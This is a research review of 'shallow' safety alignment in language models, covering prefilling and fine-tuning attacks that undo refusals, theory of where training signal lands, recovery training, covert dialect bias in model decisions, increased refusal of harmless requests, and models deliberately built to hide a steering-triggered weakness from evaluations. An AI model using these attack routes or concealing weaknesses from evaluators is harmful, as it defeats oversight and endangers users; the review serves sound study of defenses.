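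The opening of a response can also turn a refusal into a harmful answer. Llama-2-7B-Chat rarely answered the harmful requests when it wrote its own opening. When the first five tokens of a harmful answer were already in place, it gave a harmful response 42.1% of the time, and with forty tokens, 57.0%. Later training could also undo the refusals quickly. Six update steps on 100 harmful examples raised the rate of harmful responses from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the model's predictions shifted most at the first few tokens. In a separate experiment, Qi and colleagues tightly limited changes to the first five tokens and loosely limited changes to the rest. After training on harmful examples, the rate of harmful responses was 4.6%, compared with 88.9% without the limits.

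"Shallow" here refers to position in the text, not depth in the network. Changing one opening word can determine whether a person receives dangerous instructions, so these measurements don't show that safety training leaves the model's decisions unchanged. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how safety evaluations fail, similarly argues that the evidence for shallow alignment comes from selected models and does not establish that post-training affects only style.

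### Following expected harm through a response

Qi and colleagues suggested two reasons why training might change only the opening of a response. People who write example answers don't write refusals that begin halfway through a harmful answer. And once a model reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening for the reward to penalise. Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, turned this kind of reasoning into a theorem.

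The theory starts with a judge that reads a finished response y and gives it a harm score between 0 and 1. Training tries to minimise

λ · E[Harm(y)] + D(P‖P_base)

E[Harm(y)] is the average harm score of the model's responses, and λ is the weight on that average. The second term is the usual KL penalty for drifting from the base model.

Although the judge scores only the finished response, we can ask at any point how harmful it is likely to turn out. Young defines the expected harm after t tokens as

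h_t = E[Harm(y) | y₁, …, y_t]

Before the first token, h₀ is the model's average harm for that prompt. After the last token, h_t equals the judge's score. In between, each token changes the forecast by

Δ_t = h_t − h_(t−1)

These changes average to zero at every step, because a good forecast already accounts for what the next token is likely to be. The final score is h₀ plus the sum of these changes.

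Young then defines the harm information at position t as the average squared change in the forecast, I_t = E[Δ_t²]. It is large where the choice of token often changes the forecast substantially, and zero where the choice never matters. Summed over all positions, harm information equals the total variance of the harm score, so I_t measures how much of the uncertainty about the outcome is resolved by the token at position t.

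The next step connects this to training, which adjusts the weights along a gradient, the direction in which average harm changes fastest. Each token contributes to that gradient. Young shows that the contribution of token t is the average, over the openings that the model might have written before it, of

Cov(h_t, ∇ log P(y_t | y₁, …, y_(t−1)))

The second quantity in the brackets describes how a small change in the weights would raise or lower the token's probability. The covariance measures whether the tokens that become more likely also lead to more harm. Forecast changes from other positions do not contribute to this formula, because those from earlier tokens are already fixed when the model chooses token t, and those from later tokens average to zero whichever token it chooses.

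Suppose the first k tokens determine the harm score. Young calls the smallest such k the harm horizon. Beyond it, every possible next token leaves expected harm the same, so the covariance is exactly zero and later tokens contribute nothing to the gradient. More data or longer training won't change this. Where harm is nearly determined, the contribution is small, at most proportional to the square root of I_t.

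### A two-token example

In a simple example, a model's responses have only two tokens. The first token determines whether the model refuses a harmful request (probability 0.8) or complies (probability 0.2). The judge gives compliance a harm score of 1 and refusal a score of 0, whatever the second token is.

Expected harm starts at 0.2. If the model complies, it jumps to 1, a change of +0.8. If the model refuses, it drops to 0, a change of −0.2. Harm information at the first token is therefore

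I₁ = 0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × (−0.2)² = 0.128 + 0.032 = 0.16

At the second token the forecast can't change, so I₂ = 0.

The gradient follows the same pattern. If a single weight sets the log-odds of complying, the covariance at the first token is also 0.16. Lowering those log-odds by 0.1 therefore lowers expected harm by about 0.016, from 0.2 to roughly 0.184. Changing only the second token's probabilities doesn't change expected harm.

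The exact zero depends on a judge that ignores everything after the first token. Suppose instead that after complying at the first token, the model backs out at the second 10% of the time, and the judge gives those responses a score of 0. Harm information is then about 0.13 at the first token and 0.018 at the second, so the second token receives a much weaker training signal. This signal fades as training makes the model less likely to comply, because the model gets less practice at backing out. When the probability of complying has fallen to 1%, harm information at the second token is only 0.0009.

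### What a reward at the end can reach

In the two-token example, the judge reads the response only after it is complete, but the whole training signal goes to the first token and makes the model less likely to comply next time. Late feedback can therefore change the model's initial choice to comply, which is a serious problem for the claim that such feedback can only make surface corrections.

Something similar happens in mathematics. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, Alibaba, 2026) compared Qwen2.5-32B with versions trained by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Under one training method, the trained model's predictions were nearly identical to the base model's at more than 83% of token positions, and under another at more than 98%. The improvement came from the few positions that changed. When the base model wrote solutions with a small share of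 the tokens taken from the trained model, it recovered the trained model's gains. A similarly small swap in the other direction brought the trained model's accuracy down to the base level.

The changes in these solutions were largest on average near the beginning, but large changes occurred sporadically throughout. Reinforcement learning can evidently find the steps that matter anywhere in a long response. This evidence comes from mathematics, where checking an answer is much easier than judging whether advice is harmful.

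The judge also has to score the decision. Suppose the hiring assistant ranks the applicants and then remarks on the older applicant's age. If human raters object to the remark and ignore the ranking, training will mostly remove the remark, and will change the ranking only to the extent that some rankings make the remark more likely. If the raters instead compare the ranking with the applicants' qualifications, the same procedure trains the ranking itself. The feedback arrives equally late in both cases, so the different results come from what the raters evaluate.

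Young's harm score is whatever the judge measures, usually the output of a reward model. Young notes that this score may differ from true harm. When it does, training can produce a surface correction even though the gradient works exactly as the theorem describes.

### Teaching a model to recover

The reward gives no direction to tokens beyond the harm horizon, so they tend to stay close to what the base model would produce, and the base model has had no training in recovering from a bad start. The model may still be able to detect the harm, since *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that signs of harm in a model's internal states grew clearer as a harmful answer went on.

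Young proposes to supply the missing signal with a recovery penalty. The trainer chooses a set of recovery tokens, such as "Sorry", and a collection of harmful openings. Training then adds a penalty for failing to produce a recovery token at each position in those openings:

μ · Σ γ^(t−1) · [1 − P(recovery token at position t)]

Here μ sets the strength of the penalty, and γ, which is at most 1, can weaken it at later positions. The penalty doesn't depend on how often the model would write these openings itself, so it avoids the lack of practice in the two-token example.

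Beyond the harm horizon, the best trade-off between this penalty and staying close to the base model has a simple form:

log-odds of recovery after training = log-odds before training + β, with β = μγ^(t−1)

The log-odds of a probability p are ln[p/(1 − p)]. If the base model would recover with probability 0.01, its log-odds are about −4.6. A shift of 3 brings them to −1.6, a probability of about 0.17. A shift of 5 brings them to 0.4, a probability of about 0.60. The KL divergence from the base model at that position is about 0.33 for the smaller shift and 2.1 for the larger one.

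The probability of 0.17 applies to a single token. If the model had the same chance at each of ten successive tokens, it would recover about 84% of the time. In practice the chance probably falls as the harmful text grows longer and the base model becomes less likely to stop. Raising a base probability of one in a million to even odds requires a shift of about 13.8. Discounting also shrinks the shift at later tokens. With μ = 5 and γ = 0.95, the shift at the twentieth token is only about 1.9, which raises a probability of 0.01 to about 0.06.

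Young's paper contains no experiments, but Qi and colleagues had already tried a practical version of the idea. They wrote 256 training examples in which a harmful answer breaks off, sometimes mid-sentence, and turns into a refusal. In half of the training cases the harmful part ran for 1 to 100 tokens, and in the other half the refusal came at once. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further on these examples and ordinary requests. The rate of harmful responses fell from 42.1% to 2.8% when the response began with five harmful tokens, and from 57.0% to 4.5% when it began with forty. The model's predictions at later tokens also moved much further from the base model's. On ordinary instructions, its win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

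This correction came even later, after Llama-2-7B-Chat had been through safety training. It still changed how the model continued after a response had gone wrong, usually stopping it from giving users harmful instructions.

Young's penalty counts recovery words, so a model could satisfy it by apologising in the middle of an answer and then carrying on. The examples written by Qi and colleagues avoid this weakness because they contain the whole refusal. Young also points out that breaking off an answer can sometimes be worse than finishing it and adding context.

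### Where the theory may fail

The theory measures harm from the output alone and does not represent the model's internal states, so it can't show whether training has changed how a model understands a request or only what it says first. Finding out how preference training affects those states requires measuring them directly. A zero gradient means only that this kind of training doesn't improve later behaviour. That behaviour could still be good, since a base model that has seen suitable safety data in pretraining might already recover well.

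Young shows that, for small λ, the model's divergence from the base model at position t after training is at most proportional to λ²I_t, which would explain the measurements of Qi and colleagues. But this result assumes that each position has its own parameters. A real language model uses the same weights at every position, so training on the first token can also change its predictions for the hundredth.

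In an appendix, Young acknowledges that when weights are shared, later positions can change as a side effect, but argues that these changes are irrelevant to safety because they are uncorrelated with expected harm. This argument is weaker than it looks, because expected harm beyond the harm horizon is constant by definition, and a constant has zero covariance with everything. The covariance would be zero even if the side effects had taught the model to recover every time.

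The testable prediction in the appendix is that, at late positions, a safety-trained model's predictions will differ from the base model's, but the safety-trained model will be no more likely to recover. A test would start both models from the same harmful openings and compare how often they recover.

### Two other explanations

Young's explanation is about when the harm is settled, while the one in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) is about how predictable the rest of a response becomes. The paper uses "autoregressive consistency" for a language model's tendency to continue in the direction a text has already taken. After "I cannot help with", a base model already assigns high probability to the rest of a refusal, so training it to imitate refusals changes it little at those positions.

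When a model trains on an example answer, the gradient on the correct next token's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. This factor is 0.8 at p = 0.2 and 0.01 at p = 0.99. Lyu, Cai and colleagues prove that if the base model gives every later token a probability above 1 − ε, the gradients at those positions are at most proportional to √(2ε). The result holds for both supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains directly on pairs of better and worse answers.

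The measurements support this assumption only loosely. For Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions in both refusals and harmful answers, but levelled off at around 0.5. The researchers reasonably say that this is high for open-ended text, where many wordings would do, and present it as evidence for a softer version of their assumption. But 0.5 is far too low for the theorem, because with ε = 0.5, √(2ε) equals 1 and the bound no longer implies that later gradients are small.

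Predictability and the harm horizon may both matter, at different stages of training. Supervised fine-tuning trains on every token of an example answer, whether or not the token affects harm, so predictability is the natural explanation at that stage. Reinforcement learning acts mainly on tokens that affect the score, so the harm horizon is more relevant there. The Qwen team's comparison fits this division. In its mathematics experiments, supervised fine-tuning changed predictions across the whole response, much more broadly than reinforcement learning did.

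Autoregressive consistency also suggests that a safe opening may not be enough. Lyu, Cai and colleagues placed a short harmful passage partway through a refusal, and the Llama and Gemma models they tested went on to give harmful answers more than 75% of the time. This doesn't contradict Young's theorem, which concerns the responses a model writes itself, and a model would rarely interrupt its own refusal this way. But a harm horizon measured on ordinary responses can be a poor guide when somebody else controls part of the text.

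Their remedy trains the model to return to a refusal after such an interruption. For each training example, the method tries 32 positions and uses the one where the current model most favours continuing the harmful passage. They compared the method with training on plain refusals and with training on refusals that follow a harmful start, the approach of Qi and colleagues. The table gives the rate of harmful responses from Llama-2-7B-Chat as the harmful passage in the test grows from 25 to 100 tokens.

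| Further training | Harmful passage at the start | Harmful passage inside a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Plain refusals | 75.3–84.3% | 76.6–85.8% |
| Refusals after a harmful start | 3.8–20.9% | 18.4–34.3% |
| Refusals after an interruption | 6.5–21.2% | 2.7–5.9% |

Training on harmful starts and training on interruptions each partly carried over to the other situation. Both kinds of training used harmful passages of 50 tokens. When the test passage was 100 tokens long and came at the start, about a fifth of responses were still harmful. On Gemma-2-9B, training on interruptions did worse than training on harmful starts when the test passage came at the start. So the models learned more than a fixed opening phrase, but they did not learn a general ability to stop doing harm.

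*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) attributes the same pattern to unfinished training. It argues that early tokens receive a stronger signal because they influence every later prediction, whereas a late token affects little beyond itself. In Llama 3.1 8B, the KL divergence between the safety-trained and base models fell from about 1.8 at the start of a response to about 0.5 later.

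To find where safety training is incomplete, Bach and colleagues look for "base-favored tokens", which the base model gives a higher probability than the safety-trained model does. Most were punctuation, formatting and common words. This is a doubtful measure of incomplete training. Probabilities sum to 1, so any change to a prediction must make some tokens less likely than they were in the base model, and if training had changed nothing, there would be no base-favored tokens. In harmful contexts, there were more of these tokens at the start of the response, where training had changed the model most, than later (45 against 35).

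Bach and colleagues trained models to lower the scores of these tokens in harmful contexts and to imitate an exaggerated version of the safety-trained model. This worked better than the diagnosis might suggest. With harmful openings in place, the rate of harmful responses fell from 23.0% to 0.5% in Llama-2-7B-Chat, from 90.1% to 14.8% in Llama-3.1-8B, from 96.1% to 16.4% in Qwen3-8B, and from 85.9% to 44.3% in Qwen2.5-7B. General test scores changed by little more than a percentage point.

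The Qwen3-8B responses also show that a model can reason about safety and still respond harmfully. Before the extra training, 145 of its 384 responses included explicit reasoning about safety, and 136 of those were harmful. Afterwards, 231 responses included such reasoning, and only 35 of those were harmful. An overseer who rewarded any response that included safety reasoning would have rewarded mostly harmful responses from the original model.

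All of these remedies train the model on what to do once harmful text is already in the response. That should help under each explanation, so the remedies can't settle which one is right. They do show that late training can affect later tokens.

Training may be able to change later tokens even without recovery examples. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) used the ordinary DPO loss but presented the preference pairs from easy to hard, in three stages. Averaged over three models, this lowered the rate of harmful responses on unfamiliar tests by 13.6 percentage points compared with standard DPO, and they report that the effect extended beyond the first few tokens.

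Young concludes that standard objectives cannot produce deep alignment, however well developers optimise them. Kumar and colleagues' result is some evidence against that conclusion, but it isn't a clear counterexample because they also replaced the reference model after each stage with the model trained so far. The penalty for drifting then applied to each stage separately, which let the model move further from its starting point overall.

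### Training a decision that comes before the reply

If training concentrates on the tokens that determine the outcome, a developer can choose where to put those tokens. In *SHALLOWDEFEND*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a model write an assessment of the user's intent, then a one-word decision such as "COMPLY" or "REFUSE", and then its reply. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B on an equal mix of harmless conversations and conversations that build up to a harmful request over several turns. The reward depended only on the final turn. One version checked only that the decision was correct for that conversation and that some reply followed.

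Ma and colleagues compared the trained model with an untrained one that had the same instructions. The KL divergence between them was spread over the positions of the assessment, peaked near the decision and then faded. A reward that checks one word had apparently changed the reasoning that leads up to it, as Young's theory would predict if the assessment influences the decision. The measurement is indirect, though, because it was taken on replies written by the original model, which contain no assessment or decision. The researchers marked the decision's position based on where it usually falls in the trained model's own responses.

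The other results don't depend on that measurement. The average share of safe responses across five tests rose when the reward checked the decision.

| Model | Original | With instructions only | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.9% | 66.3% | 90.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.1% | 71.8% | 93.4% |

In separate tests on Llama, removing the decision line reduced safety more than any other change, while removing the assessment reduced it much less. Applying the training signal only to the tokens up to the decision still made the replies safer.

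The models also refused more harmless requests, a drawback that Ma and colleagues call modest. On one set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, refusals rose from 30.0% to 54.4% for Llama and from 15.6% to 56.8% for Qwen3. A model that refuses more than half of such requests has become more cautious without learning to distinguish them from harmful ones.

To test whether the written decision controls the reply, the researchers overwrote it in 104 conversations that ended in a harmful request. When they set it to "REFUSE", even the untrained models gave only safe replies. When they set it to "COMPLY", the untrained models became far less safe, but the trained models stayed much safer. The Llama model trained on the decision-only reward was about as safe with "COMPLY" as with its own decision.

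This last result is difficult to reconcile with Young's view of shared weights. The reward in that version did not depend on what the reply said, so the horizon fell at the decision, and any later change should have been irrelevant to safety. Yet the trained model often refused in its reply even when the preceding decision was to comply. The most likely explanation is that the weights that learned to recognise a harmful request also shape the reply.

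The protection weakened when the researchers forced a refusal and then added the beginning of a harmful reply. The trained Llama model gradually lost its advantage as the added text grew longer. The trained Qwen3 model had only a small advantage to begin with, and with enough harmful text it did no better than the untrained one.

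## What preference training leaves inside a model

After preference training, a model may stop giving harmful answers because it no longer tends to produce them, or because a later step in its computation blocks a tendency that is still there. Only the second would be a surface correction. Two studies from 2024 appeared to find something like this second case, one in a model trained to avoid toxic language and the other in models trained to avoid racist remarks.

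### Toxic neurons that training bypassed

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied GPT-2 medium, a small early language model with 24 layers. Each layer includes a block of 4,096 neurons. A neuron compares the model's current internal state x with a stored pattern k, called its key vector, and then adds some amount of a second stored vector v, its value vector, to that state. The output of the whole block is

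Σ σ(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

where σ passes on positive matches and nearly silences negative ones. Each value vector makes certain words more likely, but it has a large effect only when the state matches the neuron's key.

To find the neurons that promote toxic language, the researchers trained a probe on about 560,000 online comments labelled toxic or non-toxic. They then picked the 128 value vectors closest in direction to the probe. These vectors mostly promoted curses and insults. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the model's average toxicity score was 0.453. Subtracting one of the toxic vectors from the state in the last layer lowered the score to 0.305.

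Lee and colleagues then trained the model with DPO on pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations, which lowered its toxicity score to 0.208. Weights throughout the model, including the toxic value vectors, barely changed. Their cosine similarity before and after training was above 0.99, where 1 means an identical direction. But many tiny changes in the earlier layers together moved the internal state away from the toxic neurons' keys, so those neurons became less active. The researchers concluded that training had bypassed the model's ability to produce toxic text without removing it. When they multiplied the keys of only seven toxic neurons by ten, the score rose to 0.458, close to its level before training, and the model's general command of language was no worse.

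This shows that the ability survived and that someone with access to the weights can easily bring it back. It is weaker evidence that the trained model still tended to use that ability. Multiplying a key by ten makes any remaining match count ten times as much, and the same edit might also have raised the original model's toxicity far above 0.453.

In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), including Lee, revised the earlier explanation. They copied the post-DPO activity of the 256 most toxic neurons into the pre-DPO model. If less active toxic neurons explained the improvement, this should have reproduced most of it. It reproduced 24% in GPT-2 medium, 16.5% in Mistral-7B, and only about 3% in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B.

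The rest came from small shifts across all the neurons. Slightly more than half came to push less towards toxicity and the others pushed more, for a net reduction. Neurons whose value vectors pointed away from toxicity also contributed by becoming more active. When Yang and colleagues copied over the activity of every neuron that had shifted towards reducing toxicity, they recovered at least 85% of DPO's effect in each model, and more than 100% in two.

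They take this as a sign that harmful capabilities are only "thinly masked", since a small disruption anywhere might bring them back. But a change spread over the whole network is hard to describe as a correction to the model's wording alone.

### Knowledge and commitment

A model needs some concept of toxicity to avoid it. It may even need the ability to produce toxic words, for instance to explain a slur or translate an abusive message for a court. We should therefore expect toxic vectors to survive in both well and badly corrected models, so finding them doesn't tell us which kind we have.

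A stricter test is whether what survived preference training still affects the model's choices in ordinary use, when no experimenter is adjusting its internal states. It counts as a commitment if it does, and as knowledge or an ability if it appears only under manipulation.

The toxic neurons in GPT-2 largely fail this test. After DPO they were less active, and the model wrote much less toxic text. Some of the remaining toxicity may still come from them, since the toxicity score of 0.208 is well above zero. But a model that only continues sentences has no decision process separate from its word choice, so changing its word choice also changes its decisions.

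### What models say about a group and what they decide about its speakers

The evidence on racial prejudice concerns choices that models still make after training. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) adapts the matched-guise technique from sociolinguistics, in which people listen to recordings in two languages or dialects and judge the speakers. Because the listeners know nothing else about the speakers, differences in their judgements reveal attitudes they might not admit to.

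In the version for language models, the researchers put a text into a prompt such as "a person who says … tends to be" and measured the probability of adjectives like "intelligent" or "lazy". A text in African American English might begin "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its partner in standard American English "I am so happy". The prompt never mentions race. The researchers tested 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, on 2,019 tweets with translations and on a second set in which the two groups of texts differed in meaning, as they would in real life.

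When asked directly about African Americans, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 favoured only positive adjectives, such as "brilliant", but the adjectives they associated most strongly with speakers of African American English were all negative. Across the 12 models tested, these hidden stereotypes were more negative than any psychologists had recorded among Americans since 1933.

The prejudice extended to decisions. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, they chose conviction in 68.7% of cases when the text was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. For defendants who had committed first-degree murder, they chose death over life imprisonment in 27.7% of cases with African American English and 22.8% with standard English. These trials are artificial, but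 they pass the stricter test because the disparity appears in the verdicts themselves, without anyone altering an internal state.

Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which was not trained with human feedback, with GPT-3.5, which was, to see what that training had changed. Favourability is scored from −2 to 2.

| Stereotypes | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Strength, when asked about African Americans | 0.135 | −0.119 |
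| Favourability, when asked about African Americans | 0.221 | 1.047 |
| Strength, from dialect alone | 0.153 | 0.187 |
| Favourability, from dialect alone | −1.146 | −1.029 |

Of the four changes, only the two in the open stereotypes were statistically significant. The gap between open and hidden stereotypes widened because the models' answers about African Americans improved while their judgements of speakers stayed about the same. Hofmann and colleagues also warn that models trained with feedback show stronger hidden prejudice, but this comparison doesn't support a claim that strong. It used only nine prompts per measure, and the two models may differ in more than their feedback training.

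Preference training improved how models describe African Americans without improving how they judge a defendant. Hofmann and colleagues describe this result as racism obscured on the surface and preserved at a deeper level. But these are separate tasks, and an improvement in one can fail to carry over to the other without a prejudiced decision hidden beneath each polite description. Their own explanation is that common feedback datasets contain no examples that teach a model to treat speakers of the two dialects equally. If that is the cause, the problem lies in what the training covered, and its lateness may not matter.

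### Biased associations in models that pass bias tests

*Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024 preprint; work published in PNAS in 2025) found a similar split without using dialect. GPT-4 did well on standard bias tests. For example, when a question gave too little information to tell which of two people had done something, it correctly said so 98% of the time.

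The researchers then gave eight models a written version of the Implicit Association Test, which psychologists use to measure associations that people don't report. The model pairs each word in a list with one of two groups. A score of 1 means every pairing follows the stereotype, and 0 means no bias. In one response, GPT-4 paired all eight pleasant words with "white" and all eight unpleasant words with "black", for a score of 1. Across the models, Bai and colleagues found bias on 19 of 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health.

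The researchers also tested whether these associations carried over into the models' decisions. For example, GPT-4 wrote short profiles of a Black and a white job candidate, then recommended which of them should apply to be an executive and which a secretary. It was more likely to recommend the Black candidate for the secretary job. The models again showed bias on 19 of 21 stereotypes, though the effects were weaker than in the word test and the models refused about a fifth of the tasks.

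The decision results pass the stricter test, but the word pairings alone would not. *Could you be wrong* (2025) reports that ChatGPT, when asked in a follow-up prompt whether it could be wrong, immediately pointed out the bias in the pairings it had just made. It had the relevant knowledge, but that knowledge hadn't determined its choice of pairings.

Bai and colleagues tested only models that had already had preference training, so they couldn't measure what the training had changed. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) compared Llama 3 70B before and after post-training, using 9,232 prompts. Some prompts asked whether the model agreed with a stereotype, and others asked it to pair words. The two kinds were matched as closely as possible in length and content. Agreement with stereotypes about Black people fell from 49.6% to 8.1%, but the share of stereotyped responses in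 the word-pairing task rose from 64.1% to 91.4%, where 50% would be unbiased.

"Black" and "white" can refer to race or colour. When the prompt made clear that it meant colours, the trained model's score stayed almost the same, at 93.6%. When Sun and colleagues replaced the two words with names such as DeShawn and Jake, the score fell to 38.5%, slightly below the unbiased level. They then examined the smaller Llama 3 8B and found that, in ambiguous prompts, the trained version represented the two words mainly as colours, while the untrained version represented both meanings about equally. Their explanation is that the model's safeguards activate only when it represents race.

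To test this, the researchers took the model's internal states for "black" and "white" in the phrase "Race: black and white" and inserted them into the ambiguous prompts. Stereotyped responses fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. The insertion worked best in the early layers.

The model became less biased when it represented race more strongly, which illustrates the difference between knowledge and commitment. An auditor who found and erased leftover representations of race might have made these answers worse. In hiring, however, Karvonen and Marks reduced bias by neutralising the directions that tracked race. This may have helped because names on a résumé already signal race and the model was using that signal against applicants.

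The result also weakens the most dramatic evidence from the word test. If a model treats "black" as a colour, pairing it with "horrible" may partly reflect the old symbolism of dark and light. Bai and colleagues found less bias when they used African and Arab names, although it didn't disappear. The job recommendations don't have this problem because the model was choosing between people.

### Whether the gap has narrowed

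Newer models still show prejudice against African American English. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small OpenAI model from the GPT-4 series to rate tweets from the same 2,019 pairs. The models scored the tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, including intelligence, rudeness and laziness. They rated the tweets in African American English less favourably, and the disparity grew when the prompt showed both versions side by side, which is worrying for any system that ranks applicants.

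Naming the dialects in the prompt made the disparity even larger. Kondapally and colleagues say this contradicts the earlier finding that models are more favourable when race is explicit. Both results can be true, because labelling a tweet's dialect is different from asking what African Americans are like. The models they tested also rated the tweet's content, so a low sophistication score may partly reflect a judgement about informal writing.

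They also tried to correct the bias with more training, teaching the models to give both versions of a tweet the score that the standard English version had received. This reduced the disparity on some traits when the models rated tweets one at a time, but the improvement wasn't consistent in side-by-side comparisons. Late training aimed directly at dialect can therefore change these judgements, at least in part, which supports the view that earlier feedback training had not covered them.

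Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, tested ten models whose weights anyone can download on 260 statements by a possible tenant, neighbour or roommate. Averaged over all three settings, a negative adjective was about 17% more likely after a statement in African American English than after the same statement in standard English. Nine of the ten models showed this pattern for neighbours and all ten showed it for roommates. For tenants, the average increase was only about 3%.

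The overall effect is small, at 0.184 standard deviations, and only modestly larger than the differences that appeared when the researchers swapped in trivial statements, such as liking red or liking blue. Some opposites also both became more likely after statements in African American English, such as "dirty" and "clean" for a roommate. This suggests that part of the effect is a general disturbance caused by less familiar text. Abdullah and Orji stress that they measured associations, not decisions, so their results don't pass the stricter test by themselves.

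They also tested two varieties of Nigerian English. Models were more likely to attach negative adjectives to Nigerian Pidgin than to standard American English, with "corrupt" and "foreign" among the adjectives that rose most. They were less likely to do so for standard Nigerian English. The bias therefore depends on a dialect's prestige as well as on its speakers' race or nationality. A language model wrote the Nigerian versions, though two native speakers checked them.

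These studies give no reason to think the gap has closed, but they can't show whether it has narrowed, because each used different models, traits and scoring methods from the 2024 study. Abdullah and Orji's averages also mix base models with instruction-tuned ones, which hides the effect of post-training. Both studies tested open-weight or small models, so it is still unknown whether the strongest commercial models of late 2026 show the same prejudice.

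### How the training method changes refusal

If preference training only adjusted a model's wording, different training methods should leave similar internal computations. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three base models to refuse harmful requests in three ways. The first was supervised fine-tuning on example answers. The second added written reasoning about whether the request was safe. The third was odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO), which uses pairs of answers as DPO does but needs no reference model.

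In the table, the first figure in each cell is the share of 2,000 disguised harmful requests that got a harmful response. The second is the share of 250 harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the model refused.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 55.5% / 6.0% | 59.1% / 0.4% | 51.2% / 17.2% |
| Example answers | 47.8% / 59.6% | 44.2% / 36.0% | 35.3% / 62.4% |
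| Answers with reasoning | 45.3% / 42.8% | 38.6% / 0.8% | 36.6% / 24.0% |
| ORPO | 21.8% / 34.4% | 3.4% / 31.6% | 18.8% / 32.0% |

ORPO resisted disguised requests best, but some of its advantage may come from differences in training data. The two supervised methods used 16,000 harmless prompts and 4,000 safety prompts, while ORPO used a separate set of 11,179 prompts built from safety data. This contradicts Nguyen and colleagues' statement that they held the training data fixed.

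They measured the direction inside each model that separates its average state for harmful requests from its average state for harmless ones. In all three models, training on example answers and training with ORPO produced directions more similar to each other than to the one produced by training with reasoning. In Llama and Qwen, the separation peaked in the middle layers under the first two methods, but rose gradually through the network when the training included reasoning. Part of this difference may arise because, at the end of a prompt, a model trained to reason is about to start an explanation, while the others are about to answer or refuse.

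The researchers also replaced the activity of individual components to see which ones affected refusal. In Llama, after training on example answers, the component with the largest effect was an attention head, a part of a layer that carries information between positions in the text. This head worked against refusal. After training with reasoning, a block of neurons near the end of the network had the largest effect. Under ORPO, the effect was spread over several blocks. These differences are evidence that late training can reorganise how a model reaches a refusal. They don't show whether a tendency to comply survives underneath, so they leave the stricter test unresolved.

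The effect of steering depended on the layer. In the Gemma model trained with reasoning, pushing states towards refusal in layers 22 to 26 reduced harmful responses by 18.8 percentage points. The same push in later layers, where replacing activity had affected refusal most, reduced them by only 5.8 points. In Llama, steering damaged general abilities. At the strongest setting, the version trained on example answers fell from 35.5% correct to zero on a set of general-knowledge questions.

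Nguyen and colleagues conclude that no method they tested achieved all three of these goals: spreading refusal over many components, improving safety without harming general ability, and letting developers correct behaviour with small edits. They call this a trilemma, but testing three methods on three models can't establish that the goals conflict in principle. For instance, they count ORPO's refusals of harmless requests against it, but ordinary fine-tuning produced more such refusals in every model.

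### Models built to conceal a weakness

Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026), in *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, deliberately built models that behave safely but are easy to push into harm. They trained small, safety-trained versions of Gemma, Llama and Qwen to keep refusing harmful requests in normal use but to comply when someone added a particular vector to the model's state at one middle layer. The vector's size was 6% of the state's usual magnitude. The training also pulled each model's ordinary middle-layer states towards those of a version trained to be harmful.

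The altered models were at least as safe as the originals on direct harmful requests. A probe trained on the original model to tell refusals from harmful answers worked almost perfectly on both versions, so it did not reveal the change. Interventions did distinguish the two versions. The table shows how often each version gave harmful answers when the researchers searched for a small disturbance at the chosen layer, and how many steps of harmful fine-tuning each needed to reach 80% compliance.

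| Model | Harmful answers, original | Harmful answers, altered | Steps, original | Steps, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 3% | 54% | 10 | 5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9% | 86% | 16.7 | 5 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 48% | 82% | 25 | 5 |

Random disturbances of the same size produced harmful answers at most 12% of the time. On Llama, an automated search for a string of tokens to add to the prompt succeeded on 52% of requests with the altered model and 16% with the original. So at least one attack worked by changing only the prompt, although the search for the string used the model's internals.

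Another experiment comes close to what the argument about late correction describes. The researchers copied the altered model's middle-layer states into the original model and let the original write the answer. On Llama, the original gave harmful answers to 55% of the requests, compared with 2% when they copied in its own states. The altered model's later layers turned the same states into refusals. An early part of its computation was therefore leading towards compliance, in the sense that the original model's later layers would often have complied.

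Even so, these models don't pass the stricter test. They refused in ordinary use and gave harmful answers only when someone attacked or altered them. What survived is better described as a readiness to comply under pressure, which can still be dangerous if attackers can download the model.

The experiment proves that good behaviour and a reassuring probe result can't rule out such a weakness, because its models had both and were still weak. It doesn't prove that preference training leaves models in this condition, since Jiang and colleagues had to train for it with a special objective. They describe their result as an existence proof and say that it isn't evidence about how common such models are.

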